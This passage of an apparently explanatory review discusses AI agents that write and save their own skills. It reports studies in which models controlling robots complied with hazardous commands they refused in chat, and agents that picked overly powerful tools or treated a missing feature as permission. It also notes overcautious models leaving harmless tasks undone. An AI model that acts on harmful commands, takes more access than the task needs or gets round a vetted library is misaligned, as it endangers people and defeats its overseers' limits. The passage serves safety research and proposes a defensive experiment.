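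The whole increase came from three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no increase. Sun and colleagues also tested two of these, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and every model in their experiment refused less once it controlled the robot. The two GPT models may be cautious when they call named skills but less so at lower levels of control, though the tasks differed too much to be sure. Their caution also made them less useful, since they left a fifth or more of the harmless tasks unfinished.

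A developer who has tested an agent's refusals in chat, or while it could only call skills, should therefore test them again once it can write programs. This matters more when the agent saves skills, because a saved program can run from start to finish without calling the model. Of the 214 refusals on the physical robot, only 12 came after the robot had started moving, so models seem to check for harm mainly at the start. If the model doesn't refuse when it writes or calls a skill, it may have no later chance to do so.

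A simple precaution is to ask the model about an action in words before it acts. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a small robot study, a model refused none of 15 hazardous trials while it controlled the arm. When asked about the same situations, it named the harm and who was at risk every time. A system could ask the model about a skill before storing it and again before each use in a new setting. This would catch only hazards the model can recognise from the description it gets.

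### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments measures whether writing skills lets an agent escape the limits of a vetted library. The agents in *Practice Makes Unsafe* had a shell throughout, so they could have leaked the settings files without any skill. The agents in Shao and colleagues' tool-writing tests could write any code they liked, and the robots that Sun and colleagues used accepted harmful commands from the start. No published study appears to start with an agent that has only a vetted library, let it write skills and count how often it produces effects the library was meant to exclude.

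Two benchmarks test whether agents choose tools with more power than a task needs, but people supplied those tools, so neither benchmark tests skills that agents wrote themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) has 544 scenarios in which an agent can choose between three ordinary tools and three overly powerful ones. *FORTIS* (2026) measures how often agents pick overly powerful tools during normal work and examines their reasons. Some models preferred a tool because it needed fewer inputs. Others treated the lack of an optional feature in the ordinary tool as permission to use a stronger one. This habit is worrying because an agent with a small vetted library would often find a feature missing.

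The missing experiment could use the household robot whose family left "turn on the stove" out of its library. Two versions of the robot would write programs from the same vetted functions, but only one could save its programs as skills. Both would get a long series of kitchen jobs, some of them easier with a burner lit, and the researchers would count how often each version lit a burner or tried to.

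If the versions with and without saved skills lit the burner for the first time equally often, the fault would lie in the vetted functions, and forbidding the agent to save skills wouldn't fix it. If the version with saved skills then lit the burner more often in later jobs, the extra cases would be harm carried over by those skills. A third version could add a check on every action, as SafeHarness and LEASH do, to test whether it prevents both the first lighting and the later ones.
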